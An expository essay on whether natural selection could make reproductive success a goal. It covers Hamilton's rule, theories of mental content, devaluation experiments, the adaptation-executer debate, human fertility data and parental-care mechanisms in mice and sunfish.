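# Whether natural selection can install a goal as abstract as reproductive success

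## Fitness, drives and goals

Natural selection makes heritable traits more common when they lead their bearers to leave more descendants. It shaped the brains of animals and people, including their hunger, fear, sexual desire and attachment to a child. Little of this motivation concerns descendants as such. A fox hunts because it is hungry, and a mother gets up at night because her baby is crying. Could selection have produced a brain that wants offspring, or a long line of descendants, the way a person can want a house? Researchers in artificial intelligence face a similar question about neural networks, which are trained to improve a numerical score. A trained network may pursue what the score measures or only things that tended to accompany it.

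### Fitness and Hamilton's rule

Fitness is the expected contribution of an organism or a gene to later generations. The definition uses the expected contribution because the actual one also depends on luck. Lightning, for example, can kill a very fit animal. Fromhage and Jennions (2019), in *The Strategic Reference Gene*, compare selection to learning by trial and error. Mutations create variants of genes, the variants alter bodies and behaviour, and a variant spreads if those alterations help it to propagate, all without foresight.

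An animal can pass on its genes without breeding, because its relatives carry many of the same ones. The biologist W. D. Hamilton worked this out in 1964. Inclusive fitness, the quantity he introduced, is an organism's own reproduction plus its effects on the reproduction of its relatives, each weighted by relatedness. Relatedness is 1 for a clone, one-half for a full sibling, one-quarter for a half-sibling and one-eighth for a cousin. Hamilton's rule states when selection favours a gene for helping:

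rb > c

Here r is the relatedness between helper and recipient, b is the number of extra offspring the recipient has because of the help, and c is the number the helper gives up.

Imagine that a young bird can either raise two chicks of her own or help her full sister raise five more than the sister could alone. With r at one-half, rb is 2.5 and c is 2, so selection favours helping. To see why, suppose the bird carries a rare gene variant that inclines her to help. Each of her own chicks would inherit it with probability one-half, so giving up two means one fewer copy on average. Her sister carries the variant with probability one-half and passes it to each chick with probability one-half, so each extra chick has a one-quarter chance of inheriting it, and five carry 1.25 copies on average. Helping therefore produces a quarter of a copy more than breeding. If it added only three chicks, it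 would produce a quarter of a copy fewer. For selection to favour helping a half-sister, the help would have to add more than eight chicks.

Biologists still disagree about the exact definition of inclusive fitness. Hamilton's version excludes any offspring an animal owes to help from others, because otherwise the five extra chicks would be counted twice, in full for the sister and at half weight for the helper. The simpler version given above includes them, and Fromhage and Jennions defend it, against most theorists, as the quantity that organisms should appear designed to maximise. They avoid double counting by comparing what an individual achieves with what it would have achieved if it had been prevented from expressing the gene. When the effects of helping simply add up, this gives the same answer as Hamilton's method. The simpler version is adequate for a discussion of goals, but specialists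 have trouble defining exactly what an animal would want if it literally wanted to maximise its inclusive fitness.

### Reasons and motives

"Appear designed" is a claim about results. It leaves open what goes on in the animal's head, and here two kinds of "why" are easy to run together. The evolutionary reason for a behaviour is the effect that made it spread. The motive is whatever in the animal produces the behaviour now. Rubin (2024), in *Inclusive Fitness and Kin Selection*, describes a bird that staggers away from its nest with trembling wings, draws a predator after it and flies off at the last moment. She also describes a worker honey bee that gathers pollen to feed her mother's larvae and never has young of her own. Biologists call both behaviours altruistic because the actor pays a cost in fitness and others gain. Rubin stresses that the label implies no intention at all. The bee's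 work has an evolutionary reason that runs through relatedness, while her motive may be nothing grander than a response to the flower or the larva in front of her. (The view that organisms execute adaptations, and do not pursue fitness, generalises from cases like hers.)

Motives include drives and goals. A drive is an innate motivation that particular cues or bodily states trigger or satisfy; hunger is the standard example. A goal is an outcome that an agent represents and selects its actions to bring about. Someone who goes to a shop for bread has a goal, since she can't see the bread and chooses her route based on where she thinks the shop is. Drives and goals often work together, and hunger may have prompted her trip.

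Having a goal requires concepts and a world model. A concept is a category that groups things as one kind regardless of how they currently look, and that an animal can use when none of them is present. A world model is a set of representations of how things are and how they change, which an animal can use to predict what an action would lead to. A world model can be simple, such as a rat's representation that pressing a lever brings a sugar pellet.

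A motive connected with reproduction could have any of several targets, from the sight of a gaping mouth to inclusive fitness. The table orders these targets by abstractness. Its examples are illustrations in which the motive is stipulated, and the last column gives a case where the agent gets what it wants but the next target down is not met.

| Level | Target | Behaviour aimed at it | Satisfied, although the next target is not |
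|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Signs of an infant | A bird pushes food into any gaping mouth in the nest | The mouth belongs to a painted model |
| 2 | Care of a particular infant | A seal searches a crowded beach for one pup and drives others off | The pup is another seal's |
| 3 | Having children of one's own | A couple goes through fertility treatment | The children leave no children themselves |
| 4 | Surviving descendants | A farmer puts land in trust for great-grandchildren he will never meet | His sister's line dies out, though he could have saved it at almost no cost |
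| 5 | Inclusive fitness | A woman forgoes two children to pay for her sister's five, having done the sum | None: this is the top of the scale |

Behaviour can serve a level without aiming at it. The worker bee serves the fifth level, but a motive at the first would be enough to explain her behaviour. Behaviour aimed at inclusive fitness itself is so unusual that the best-known example is a joke by the geneticist J. B. S. Haldane. As Rubin recounts, Haldane said that he would lay down his life for "two brothers or eight cousins". By Hamilton's weights, either group counts exactly as much as Haldane himself.

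### The frog and the fly

Nobody specifies a real animal's motive, so an observer has to infer it from what the animal does. In ordinary conditions, the same act is consistent with several goals. Philosophers illustrate this problem with a frog that snaps at a passing fly. The frog's goal could be to catch flies, food, or any small, dark, moving object.

Jerome Lettvin and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology reported in *What the Frog's Eye Tells the Frog's Brain* (1959) that a frog will starve among food that does not move, and that it chooses what to eat by size and movement alone. An excerpt, *A system for detecting an accessible bug*, describes nerve fibres that respond best when a small dark object enters their field, stops, and then moves about intermittently. Changes in lighting and a moving background do not affect the response. The team was tempted to call these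 fibres "bug perceivers". The frog's behaviour in a pond does not show whether it is after flies, food, or small dark moving things, because these mostly coincide there and its tongue goes out in the same way in each case.

The history of selection does not clearly settle the matter. Several philosophers have tried to determine the content of a mental state from its biological function, but they disagree about the result, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* explains.

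Fred Dretske proposed that an inner state represents whatever it has the function of indicating. He then recognised that some ocean bacteria pose a problem for this proposal. Tiny magnets inside them align with the earth's magnetic field and so steer them down to sediment without oxygen, where they thrive. A bar magnet held nearby can lead them up to their death. It is unclear whether these bacteria have made a mistake about oxygen or correctly followed magnetic north, because selection favoured both, the second as the means to the first. In 1986 Dretske answered that a creature definitely represents the distant thing rather than the cue only if it can learn new ways of detecting that thing, with no fixed limit on how many. He later dropped this as a condition for having content at all, but kept it for the kind of content that explains behaviour.

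Ruth Millikan works out what the frog's visual signal means by looking at the systems that use it. A frog's snap helped its ancestors only when there was food where the tongue landed, so for her the signal means frog food. Karen Neander looks instead at what the visual system can respond to. The frog's eye cannot detect nutrients, and selection cannot have favoured an ability that frogs never had. For her, the signal therefore means something small, dark and moving, and its usefulness as a guide to food is part of the background history. *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things* lists more than a dozen attempts to solve the problem and concludes that some of the most important objections remain unanswered.

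The choice between these theories affects what would count as a desire for offspring. David Papineau applies a theory of Millikan's general type to desires, so that a desire is for whatever effect led selection to favour it. Taken strictly, this could make sexual desire a desire for babies by definition, which would settle whether selection can install a goal of having offspring without any study of animals. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises the objection that a person might want sex and not babies, even if the babies were what mattered for fitness. Neander's approach is more useful for studying goals because it separates the motive from the evolutionary reason for it and focuses on what the animal's machinery can respond to. Dretske's early condition is also useful in practice, because finding new routes to the same outcome when the old ones fail is fairly good evidence that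 the outcome is the animal's goal.

### The separation test

An organism's behavior under ordinary conditions can leave it unclear whether the organism pursues reproductive success or only a proxy for it. A proxy is something that was correlated with reproductive success in past environments and that the organism responds to or seeks. A separation test resolves the ambiguity with a case in which the proxy and the supposed goal favor different choices and the agent can tell that they do, so its choice shows which one it pursues.

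The philosopher Paul Pietroski invented an example, retold in the encyclopedia, about creatures called kimu. The kimu are colour-blind until a mutation lets some of them see red. Those kimu enjoy seeing red, and climb the nearest hill each morning for the sunrise or the red flowers. Predators called snorf hunt in the valley at dawn, so the climbers survive and the mutation spreads. On Millikan's theory, the kimu's inner state means something like "fewer snorf this way", a consequence she later accepted. Pietroski finds that reading implausible and points out that if someone planted a red flag in a crowd of snorf, the kimu would go and join them. Their liking for red therefore steers the climbing, whatever their inner state means.

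The example does not show that a kimu prefers red to safety, though. Pietroski allows that kimus may be unable to recognise a snorf at all, in which case they never face a choice between the two. Similarly, Lettvin's frog starves among motionless insects because it cannot detect them. This rules out a general pursuit of food, but it is no evidence that the frog ranks movement above eating. The agent must therefore be able to tell the difference, because otherwise an observer cannot distinguish an agent that lacks the goal from one that has it and is mistaken about the facts.

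Psychologists run a similar test in the laboratory. In *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation* (1981), Adams and Dickinson asked whether a rat presses a lever out of habit or because it wants what the lever brings. *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain* (Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson, 2005) describes the procedure. Hungry rats first learned to press a lever for sugar pellets. The experimenters then let one group eat pellets and made them ill with an injection of lithium chloride, repeating this until they ate fewer pellets. A second group had the pellets and the illness at separate times. When all the rats got the lever back, it no longer delivered food, and the first group pressed it less than the second.

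The result is informative because the lever was disconnected during the test. No pellets arrived, so the rats could not learn then that pressing led to something nasty. They had to combine two things they had learned separately, that the lever brings pellets and that the pellets are now bad. If pressing had been purely a habit, they would have kept pressing as before.

Later work complicated this picture. In one set of experiments, a single bout of illness reduced lever pressing only in rats that had tasted the sugar again afterwards and found it unpleasant. Robert Rescorla found the reduction without a second taste. Balleine and colleagues attributed the difference to how close the action was to the food. They had thirsty rats press a lever and then pull a chain, or the reverse, for sugar solution. Illness straight after the session reduced the second action, which was closer to the reward,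 but not the first. In a further experiment, tasting the sugar again reduced the first action as well.

Hunger behaves in a similar way. In *Motivational control after extended instrumental training*, Dickinson, Balleine and colleagues found that making rats less hungry had no detectable effect on their lever pressing in such a test, unless they had already eaten the pellets while not hungry. So hunger seems to have affected pressing through a value that the rats had learned to put on the pellets by eating them, rather than directly. Dickinson also concluded that the same activity can be a goal-directed action or a habit depending on how the animal learned it, and that long training tends to produce habits when it hides the link between effort and reward. When an animal fails the test, then, it may only be because a habit has taken over from a goal.

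For nearly all of human history, people had children through sex. Contraception lets couples have sex without conceiving, and they use it for that reason. If people wanted sex only as a means to having children, they would have no reason to have it while using reliable contraception. This is good evidence that people also want sex for its own sake.

Contraceptive use is much weaker evidence about whether people also want children. Whether any such desire evolved is a separate question. In the rat experiments, the rats still expected the lever to produce its usual result, but the experimenters had made that result less valuable to them. A contraceptive prevents pregnancy without changing how much a couple values having a child, so they may use the pill for six years and then stop because they want a baby. Contraceptive use also doesn't rule out a more abstract goal, such as having surviving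 descendants. Parents who cared only about that might still space their births if children born too close together were more likely to die. A person would be evidence against such a goal if they turned down a choice that they understood would leave them more surviving descendants and that required almost no sacrifice of anything else they valued.

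## The view that organisms execute adaptations

Evolutionary psychologists have a general account of what animals and people pursue. Its best-known statement is in *The Psychological Foundations of Culture*, where the anthropologist John Tooby and the psychologist Leda Cosmides (1992) wrote that "individual organisms are best thought of as adaptation-executers rather than as fitness-maximizers". An adaptation is a feature that spread because it solved a recurring problem for an organism's ancestors, such as finding food or avoiding disease. An organism executes an adaptation when an evolved mechanism responds to its usual cues and produces its usual behaviour, without any representation of fitness.

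Tooby and Cosmides (1990) defend this view in *The Past Explains the Present* by pointing out that an animal receives its genes at conception, before it meets any of the situations it will face. Selection has acted only on its ancestors, and favoured mechanisms that did well on average in ancestral conditions. If the animal behaves adaptively now, that is because present conditions still resemble the old ones in the ways that matter to those mechanisms. They write that the organism "blindly executes the programs it inherits".

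Incest avoidance is one example. Children of close relatives are more likely to inherit two copies of a harmful gene, so selection favoured people who were not attracted to their siblings. Nobody can perceive shared genes directly, but for most of human history children who grew up in close contact were usually kin. The mechanism that evolved appears to rely on this cue and to dampen sexual interest between people who spent their first years together. On Israeli kibbutzim, unrelated children grew up in small groups from infancy, and later they lacked sexual interest in each other. They knew they were not siblings, so this comes close to testing whether the aversion depends on the cue or on knowledge of kinship, and it followed the cue.

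Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about artificial intelligence, made the idea familiar outside biology with his 2007 essay *Adaptation-Executers, Not Fitness-Maximizers*. Fifty thousand years ago sugar and fat were scarce, and people who liked their taste ate better and left more children. Taste buds have not changed since, but calories are now so plentiful in rich countries that they do harm. According to the LessWrong Wiki's *Adaptation executors*, people on a bad diet would begin to find lettuce delicious if taste buds were trying to maximise fitness. Yudkowsky compares taste buds to a Phillips screwdriver, whose purpose was only in its designer's mind and which does not reshape itself to fit a flat-head screw.

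Yudkowsky also claims that nobody deliberately trying to maximise their inclusive fitness would eat a cookie unless they were starving. That is too strong, since such a person might accept one to make a good impression on a prospective mother-in-law, but most cookie eating clearly has nothing to do with descendants. The example is less informative about the person as a whole than about their taste buds. Taste buds are sensors and cannot represent anything as remote as a grandchild, but people can, and some give up sweets so that they will live to see their grandchildren grow up.

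### Symons's argument against a general mechanism

In *Adaptiveness and Adaptation* (1990), the anthropologist Donald Symons agreed with Tooby and Cosmides that a brain cannot, even in theory, be a general device for maximising fitness. He was responding to Robin Dunbar, who had suggested that the varied social behaviour within a species might come from individuals applying one deep rule, such as "Maximize the number of offspring you rear to maturity", to different circumstances. Symons replied that a brain with such a rule would be like a chess program consisting only of the rule "win". He returned to the subject in a 1992 chapter, *On the Use and Misuse of Darwinism in the Study of Human Behavior*.

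"Reproduce" doesn't specify an action, just as "win" doesn't specify a move in a game. What promotes reproduction differs between species, and within a species it differs with sex, age and situation. One example is a hypothesis about pregnancy sickness that Symons cites. Bitter and pungent tastes often signal toxins that can harm an embryo, so a woman in early pregnancy may benefit from finding them disgusting, whereas the same disgust could keep a hungry man from eating. An animal whose only rule was "reproduce" would have to work out all such facts for itself. Trial and error would help little, because the number of surviving descendants becomes known a generation or more after the act.

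No sense organ detects fitness, or even most of the facts on which fitness depends. Discussing men's attraction to young women, Symons argues that selection can only have designed mechanisms that respond to visible features, such as skin texture, that reliably went along with age in past environments. In his view, it cannot have designed a mechanism that detects a woman's age as such.

This argument works against a brain that contains only the general rule, but it is much weaker against one that has reproduction as one of its goals along with specialised machinery for pursuing it. Chess programs have since shown this difference. The designers of AlphaZero, which DeepMind announced in 2017, gave it the rules of chess, a method of searching ahead and a score for wins, draws and losses, but no advice on strategy. By playing against itself, it learned to estimate how a game would end from a given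 position, and it used those estimates to choose moves. So a program can choose its moves in order to win, but it needs much more than that goal. AlphaZero had the exact rules and millions of practice games, and an animal has no equivalent of either for leaving descendants.

The lack of a sense organ for reproductive success doesn't rule it out as a goal either. No sense organ detects checkmate or home ownership, but people can pursue both because they have learned concepts that connect these goals to what they can see. Symons's argument doesn't address whether selection could have made use of such concepts.

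### The Darwinian anthropologists

Symons was criticising a serious view held by Richard Alexander, William Irons, Paul Turke and others, whom he called Darwinian anthropologists. They expected people to adjust their behaviour to circumstances in ways that raised their reproductive success. Irons studied the Yomut Turkmen of northern Iran and found that richer men had more children than poorer ones. In *Natural Selection on Male Wealth in Humans*, Nettle and Pollet (2008) describe his view that men strive for cultural goals such as wealth and status in order to convert them into reproductive success.

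Later figures from other societies fit the pattern. Nettle and Pollet measured the link between men's wealth and their number of children with a standardised slope, which is zero if richer men have no more children than poorer men and rises as the link gets stronger. It averaged 0.63 in two Kenyan societies with extensive polygyny, the Mukogodo and the Kipsigis, and 0.24 in three historical farming populations of European origin. The Kenyan average is higher than more than nine-tenths of the slopes in a large database of field studies on other species.

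The school's most interesting evidence concerned flexibility. In parts of Tibet several men may share one wife. J. H. Crook and S. J. Crook collected data on births there and concluded that the arrangement raises fitness in some of the conditions Tibetans have faced, which include landlords, taxes and agricultural estates. These are too recent for selection to have built a mechanism for them. If people's behaviour still tracks reproductive success, something fairly general in the mind seems to be doing the tracking. Turke thought it was consciousness, which lets people play out social situations in advance and which, he argued, evolved to handle the novelties that culture keeps producing. Alexander, who was more cautious, granted that culture does not follow the interests of genes precisely, and claimed only that historically it had done so much more closely than one might have imagined.

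As Symons notes, these anthropologists vehemently denied that people consciously try to maximise fitness. Their hypothesis was therefore mostly about behaviour. A Tibetan family might keep its land together for the sake of the land, and have more descendants as a result.

Tooby and Cosmides instead explain flexibility by conditional rules. The cleaner fish *Labroides dimidiatus* typically begins life as a female and turns into a male when it becomes the largest fish in its group. A rule linking relative size to sex is enough to produce this change, though to an observer it could look like a shrewd response to a reproductive opportunity. A set of such rules could also make human behaviour vary adaptively, at least where new situations contain the cues the rules evolved to respond to.

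Symons adds that we can learn almost nothing about the mechanism behind a behaviour from its correlation with the number of offspring. People who step out of the way of oncoming trucks probably have more children than people who don't, but nobody would use that fact to study how people see trucks. He also describes obviously harmful behaviour among the Efe, hunter-gatherers of the Ituri Forest, where about half the men smoke. An anthropologist who lived with them knew Efe who walked four and a half hours to a village, worked for two hours and walked back, for enough tobacco and cannabis to last twelve hours. Men who smoked tended to be poorer, and poorer men tended to have less success in obtaining wives.

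These replies weaken the evidence for a general mechanism but don't show that there isn't one. If, as Symons's point about trucks implies, high fertility among rich men cannot show that they seek reproductive success, then low fertility alone cannot show that they don't.

### Wealth and children in rich societies

Low fertility among successful people nevertheless caused the most trouble. Vining (1986), in *Social versus reproductive success*, took the basic assumption of sociobiology, the evolutionary study of social behaviour, to be that individuals exploit favourable conditions to increase their genetic representation in the next generation. He reviewed evidence that more advantaged people in modern populations have fewer children. Kanazawa (2003), in *Can Evolutionary Psychology Explain Reproductive Behavior in the Contemporary United States?*, summarises some of this evidence. In England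 and Wales, couples in higher classes had fewer surviving children. In Japan and the United States, prominent and wealthy men from lists such as *Who's Who* had no more children than the average for people born in the same years.

Daniel Pérusse, an anthropologist in Montreal, suspected that the old link between status and reproduction survived one step further back. Selection had given men a desire for sex, and before contraception this was enough, because men who had more sex with more partners fathered more children. Pérusse, in *Cultural and reproductive success in industrial societies* (1993), therefore compared men's status with their actual number of children and also with the number of conceptions they could have expected without contraception. He estimated the latter as follows:

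NPC = Σ [1 − (1 − p)^Pᵢ]

Here NPC is the number of potential conceptions, p is the probability that a single act of intercourse leads to conception, and Pᵢ is the number of acts with partner i. The term in square brackets is the probability of at least one conception with that partner, and the sum runs over all the man's partners in a given period. If p is 0.03, a man who has sex a hundred times with one woman scores 0.95, and a man who has sex ten times with each of ten women scores 2.63. The measure gives much more weight to additional partners than to additional sex with the same partner, because a woman who is already pregnant cannot conceive again.

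Pérusse sampled 433 men, all French-speaking white Quebecers. Controlling for age, he found a correlation of 0.00 between status and actual number of children. The correlation between status and potential conceptions was 0.16, and among unmarried men in their thirties it was 0.63. In the abstract, Pérusse reports that status accounts for "as much as 62%" of the variance in potential fertility. Squaring a correlation gives the share of variance it accounts for, which is under 3% for the whole sample and about 40% for the unmarried men in their thirties, so the 62% can only describe a part of the data where the correlation was stronger.

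The sample was also poor. Pérusse calls it representative, but according to Kanazawa he recruited it through acquaintances of students at two universities, and some subgroups had only 8 or 14 members. Kanazawa repeated the test with the General Social Survey, a large, representative American survey. After adjustment for age, race, religion and marital status, men with higher incomes reported more sexual partners and more frequent sex. The effect was modest, since income and the other factors together explained only 4% of the variation in lifetime partners. Income had a very slight negative correlation with the number of children.

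Both authors conclude that high-status men would have more children if contraception did not exist. This assumes that the men would have had the same sex lives without it, which is doubtful for people who use contraceptives because they do not want a child. The studies fit the idea that men have a drive for sex and that status helps them satisfy it. They do not test whether men want children, because a man who wants many partners and two children would produce the same data as one who wants only the partners.

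More recent work has revised the findings that Vining set out to explain. Nettle and Pollet argue that some earlier studies included people who had not finished having children, or used measures of status that mixed income with education, which tends to reduce family size. They used a study of everyone born in Britain in one week of March 1958, and looked at those with earnings at age 46. Richer men had more children (a slope of 0.10) and richer women had fewer (−0.18). The result for men arose because richer men were less likely to be childless. A man with about 2.7 times the income of another had less than half the odds of being childless, but among fathers income had no significant effect on the number of children. Hopcroft (2022) also found that men with higher status have more children and that women with higher incomes of their own have fewer.

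So Vining's problem was partly an artefact, at least for men. The British figures still don't suggest that people are trying to maximise their descendants, because if they were, fathers with more money would have used it to raise more children. A simpler explanation is that poor men have trouble finding partners. The figures for women are harder to interpret, since having children often reduces a woman's earnings.

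Better evidence comes from Symons's observation that most people in industrial societies choose to have many fewer children than they know they could have. They can see that some couples with ordinary means have very large families, but few follow their example. In a rich country nearly all the extra children would survive, so this is good evidence that having as many descendants as possible is not most people's overriding goal. But large families are expensive and exhausting, so a couple who stop at two may still care about descendants to some degree.

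### Behaving as if to maximise fitness

Biologists often say that animals behave as if they were trying to maximise their fitness. This describes the results of behaviour, not its motives, as does the claim that organisms appear designed to maximise fitness. The biologist Alan Grafen calls it the analogy of the individual as a maximising agent. An ecologist who uses the analogy asks which available option would be rational for an organism that wanted to maximise its fitness, and then expects the organism to choose it. The method works equally well for organisms that want nothing, such as trees. In his Formal Darwinism project, Grafen tries to justify the analogy by proving mathematical links between changes in gene frequency and the choice of an optimal strategy.

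Birch, in *Natural selection and the maximization of fitness*, doubts that any general justification exists. He separates claims about the average fitness of a population from claims about individuals. Selection can lower average fitness. In a forest, a tree that outgrows its neighbours gets more light, so selection favours height. Eventually all the trees are tall and have put a lot of resources into their trunks, but they get no more light than they would if all of them were short. The claim about individuals is that a population is at a stable equilibrium if and only if every organism has the fittest phenotype available to it. The tall forest can still meet this condition, because each tree may be doing the best it can given the height of the others.

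Sickle-cell anaemia is a problem even for this version. A person with one copy of the sickle-cell gene is resistant to malaria, while a person with two copies has a serious blood disease. Where malaria is common, people with one copy are the fittest, so selection keeps both forms of the gene in the population. But when two people with one copy each have children, on average a quarter of the children have two copies and another quarter have none. The population can therefore stay at an equilibrium where many individuals are far from the best available phenotype.

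Peter Hammerstein replied that such equilibria are like temporary stops on a streetcar line. Given enough time, a mutation may arise that overcomes the genetic obstacle, and at the final stop each organism does the best it can. Birch concludes that Grafen's links do not establish a biologically significant maximisation principle. He recommends looking for principles that hold under certain conditions and then showing that the evolution of a particular trait met those conditions.

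Resolving this dispute would not settle what organisms want. Even if Grafen is right, a bird may lay the best number of eggs for its territory by following a rule that ties laying to food, without wanting offspring. A person may also want descendants but pursue that goal badly, which is consistent with Birch's view.

### What did not evolve and what could not

The claim that organisms do not pursue fitness is about what selection has produced. It would take a separate argument to show that selection could not have produced organisms that do. Tooby and Cosmides accept that some evolved mechanisms seek goals. If selection had given people a desire for living grandchildren, that desire would also be an adaptation.

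Their point about timing doesn't rule it out either. Selection can only favour what worked on average in the past, but having offspring has contributed to fitness in every environment any animal's ancestors lived in. Sweetness stopped being a good guide to a healthy diet once food became cheap. A desire for surviving offspring would have been much less vulnerable to such changes.

The absence of a trait is weak evidence that it is impossible. Feathers are possible and keep birds warm, yet no mammal has them. Fur already keeps mammals warm, and the mutations that would lead from fur to feathers may never have occurred or may have been useless until many of them were in place. Selection may likewise have failed to produce a goal of having descendants because hunger, sexual desire and attachment to infants already led animals to reproduce. Anyone who claims that selection could not have produced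 this goal has to identify the obstacle. Perhaps most brains cannot form a concept of offspring, or perhaps genes cannot make a brain value the concept once it has formed.

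## How animals look after offspring without a concept of offspring

Animals can look after their own young without a concept of offspring. For this behaviour to evolve, some cue must usually accompany an animal's own young, and animals must differ genetically in how they respond to it. For example, a variant that made birds push food into open mouths in their nest would have spread, because most of those mouths belonged to their own chicks. Later variants can add a second cue or make the response stronger at certain times.

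How reliable the cue has to be depends on the costs. Let p be the probability that the young are the carer's own, b the number of extra young that survive because of the care, and c the number of later offspring the carer gives up. If the young are otherwise unrelated to the carer, selection favours care when

pb > c

A parent is equally related to its present and future offspring, so relatedness doesn't affect the comparison between them. Suppose that guarding a nest saves 40 young but leaves the guard with 24 fewer offspring later. If p is the probability that each of the young is the guard's own, guarding increases its expected number of offspring when p is above 0.6. The animal doesn't have to estimate p. It only has to give more care when it meets cues that were associated with a high p in the past.

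### The male mouse's timer

Male house mice often kill newborn pups. This can benefit a male because a nursing female is infertile and may come back into heat once her litter is dead (d'Isa, Bebas and colleagues, *Killing behaviors in rodents*, 2026). Killing his own pups would badly harm his reproductive success, but he doesn't seem to recognise them. *Genetic Mediation of Infanticide and Parental Behavior* (Perrigo, Belvin and colleagues, 1993) reports that a pup's relatedness to an adult makes no detectable difference to whether the adult attacks it.

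Whether a male mouse attacks pups or cares for them depends on when he last mated. Researchers tested each male by putting a pup one to three days old at the far end of his cage, inside a protective mesh tube when they could. In a laboratory strain called CF-1, about half of the males that had never mated attacked. Immediately after mating, 90% did. About three weeks later, when any litter they had fathered would be born, almost none attacked, and most carried the pup to their nest, groomed it and kept it warm. Many began killing again 50 to 60 days after mating, when their own young would have been weaned. Males from a wild stock, descended from mice trapped in Canadian granaries, changed on much the same schedule.

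CF-1 males go through this sequence even if they have no contact with the female after mating, so something in the male must keep time for about three weeks. Perrigo, Bryant and vom Saal (1990), in *A Unique Neural Timing System Prevents Male Mice from Harming Their Own Offspring*, tested whether this timer measures hours or counts days. They kept some males on artificial days of 22 hours, half light and half dark, and others on days of 27 hours. If the timer measures hours, both groups should stop killing after the same number of hours. If it counts days, the males on short days should stop first, and they did. Perrigo, Belvin and vom Saal (1992), in *Time and Sex in the Male Mouse*, also report that the change tracked the number of light-dark cycles since ejaculation.

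This means the timer can go wrong. A male that stopped killing pups 20 cycles after mating would stop after 18.3 ordinary days on the short schedule and 22.5 on the long one. CF-1 females give birth about 19 days after mating. If the long schedule didn't change the length of pregnancy, a male on it could meet his own newborn pups while he was still likely to kill them.

Perrigo, Belvin and vom Saal (1991) found in *Individual variation in the neural timing of infanticide and parental behavior* that the sequence also occurs without a cycle of light and dark, so the timer is more than a count of sunrises. Constant light made the change happen earlier, and constant darkness delayed it. Counting days on the mouse's internal clock doesn't explain this well, because that clock usually runs slower in constant light, which should have delayed the change. The group could not explain the timer by any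 known physiological mechanism.

In other strains, mating alone has less effect. In one experiment that d'Isa and colleagues review, mating did little to stop male house mice from killing pups unless they then lived with the pregnant female. Living beside her, even with wire mesh between them, stopped virtually all the mated males from killing but had no effect on unmated males. She may release a chemical signal that works only on males that have mated. The neuroscientist Catherine Dulac described an intermediate result in the Harvard Gazette's *Parental controls* (2014). When her team separated males from females immediately after mating, half of the males behaved paternally three weeks later. Strains seem to differ in how much they rely on each of several overlapping mechanisms.

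The separation test for a goal of having offspring is to give a mated male pups that he did not father. Tsuneoka and colleagues (2015) note that males that have mated and lived with a pregnant female care for such pups too. Elwood and Stolzenberg (2020), in *Flipping the parental switch*, conclude that the male's own state changes, and that he does not come to recognise the young, their mother or the place where he mated. The mechanism therefore responds only to signs of an infant, the first level of abstraction. It still serves the third level, children of one's own, because the pups a male meets three weeks after mating are often his. He doesn't need to know how long pregnancy lasts, or that mating has anything to do with pups. But he apparently can't tell his own pups from others, so the test doesn't show that he would ignore the difference if he could.

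### The brain circuit for parental care

Neuroscientists have traced much of the brain circuitry that the male's timer must act on. Many of the important cells are in the medial preoptic area, a small region at the front of the hypothalamus, at the base of the brain. Some neurons there produce galanin, a small signalling protein that researchers use to identify them.

Dulac's laboratory studied these neurons in *Galanin Neurons in the Medial Preoptic Area Govern Parental Behaviour* (Wu, Autry and colleagues, 2014). The neurons were active when mothers, fathers and virgin females looked after pups. When the team destroyed many of them, parental care broke down, and some virgin females attacked pups they would normally have cared for. The team also made the neurons sensitive to light in virgin males, which had no offspring. When light activated the neurons, these males attacked pups less and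 groomed them more.

In *Functional Circuit Architecture Underlying Parental Behaviour* (2018), Kohl, Babayan and colleagues found that the galanin neurons receive input from about twenty brain areas and send output to about as many. Largely separate groups of them control different parts of parenting:

- Neurons that project to the periaqueductal grey, an area of the midbrain, promote grooming. Silencing them reduced it.
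- Neurons that project to the ventral tegmental area, which is involved in motivation, made mice cross a barrier to reach pups more often. They did not change how the mice treated the pups once they got there.
- Neurons that project to the medial amygdala, which processes social odours, reduced the animals' interest in other adults.

The circuit responds to signs of a pup. *Cellular Composition of the Preoptic Area Regulating Sleep, Parental, and Sexual Behavior* reports that a pup's chemical signals and ultrasonic calls prompt adults to carry it to the nest. The same pup can provoke an attack through the vomeronasal organ, a structure in the nose that detects pheromones. After Dulac's team removed this organ from virgin males, the males built nests, groomed the pups and huddled over them. Dulac told Harvard Magazine that they became "perfect dads". The operation removed one of their ways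 of sensing pups without giving them any new information about whose pups these were.

More recent research has focused on the circuits for attack. *Neural basis for behavioral plasticity during the parental life-stage transition in mice* describes neurons in the perifornical area, another part of the hypothalamus, that are active when mice of either sex attack infants and that promote these attacks. Another group of neurons runs from near the hippocampus to the medial preoptic area. According to *A holistic review of fatherhood in humans and non-human animals*, activating this group makes even fathers more likely to attack, while neurons that release the hormone oxytocin can inhibit these neurons. Smithsonian Magazine's *Some Mice Are Doting Dads While Others Ignore or Attack Their Offspring* covers a study in which the social environment suppressed male parenting by changing the activity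 of the gene *Agouti* in the medial preoptic area.

Crossing a barrier to reach a pup looks like pursuing a goal, and some parental behaviour may well be goal-directed. Warren Wilsoncroft's *Babies by Bar-Press* (1969) describes an experiment in which mother rats repeatedly pressed a bar that sent a pup down a chute, and carried each pup to the nest. If a rat presses the bar because it expects a pup, it has a goal, but that goal could simply be to have a pup in the nest.

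### Paternity cues in bluegill sunfish

The mouse's timer responds to a single past event, but bluegill sunfish revise their care as new cues arrive. Large males of this North American freshwater fish dig nests, attract females and guard the eggs and newly hatched fry. Smaller males, called sneakers, dart into the nest during spawning and fertilise some of the eggs. Other males look like females and slip in beside the pair. A guarding male may therefore be looking after many young that are not his.

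In *Decisions about Parental Care in Response to Perceived Paternity* (2003), Bryan Neff tested whether guards adjust their care to the presence of sneakers. During spawning, he put sneakers in transparent containers next to some nests, so that the guards could see them but they could not fertilise any eggs. Males that had seen the sneakers defended their eggs against a predator less strongly than other males did. Once the eggs hatched, these males recovered much of their willingness to defend. A male can tell his own fry from another male's by the chemical cues they release, and in these nests the cues indicated that the brood was his.

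In a second experiment, Neff swapped some eggs between nests. The guards defended the eggs as usual, since they had seen no sign of a rival during spawning. After hatching, when they could smell the fry, they defended less.

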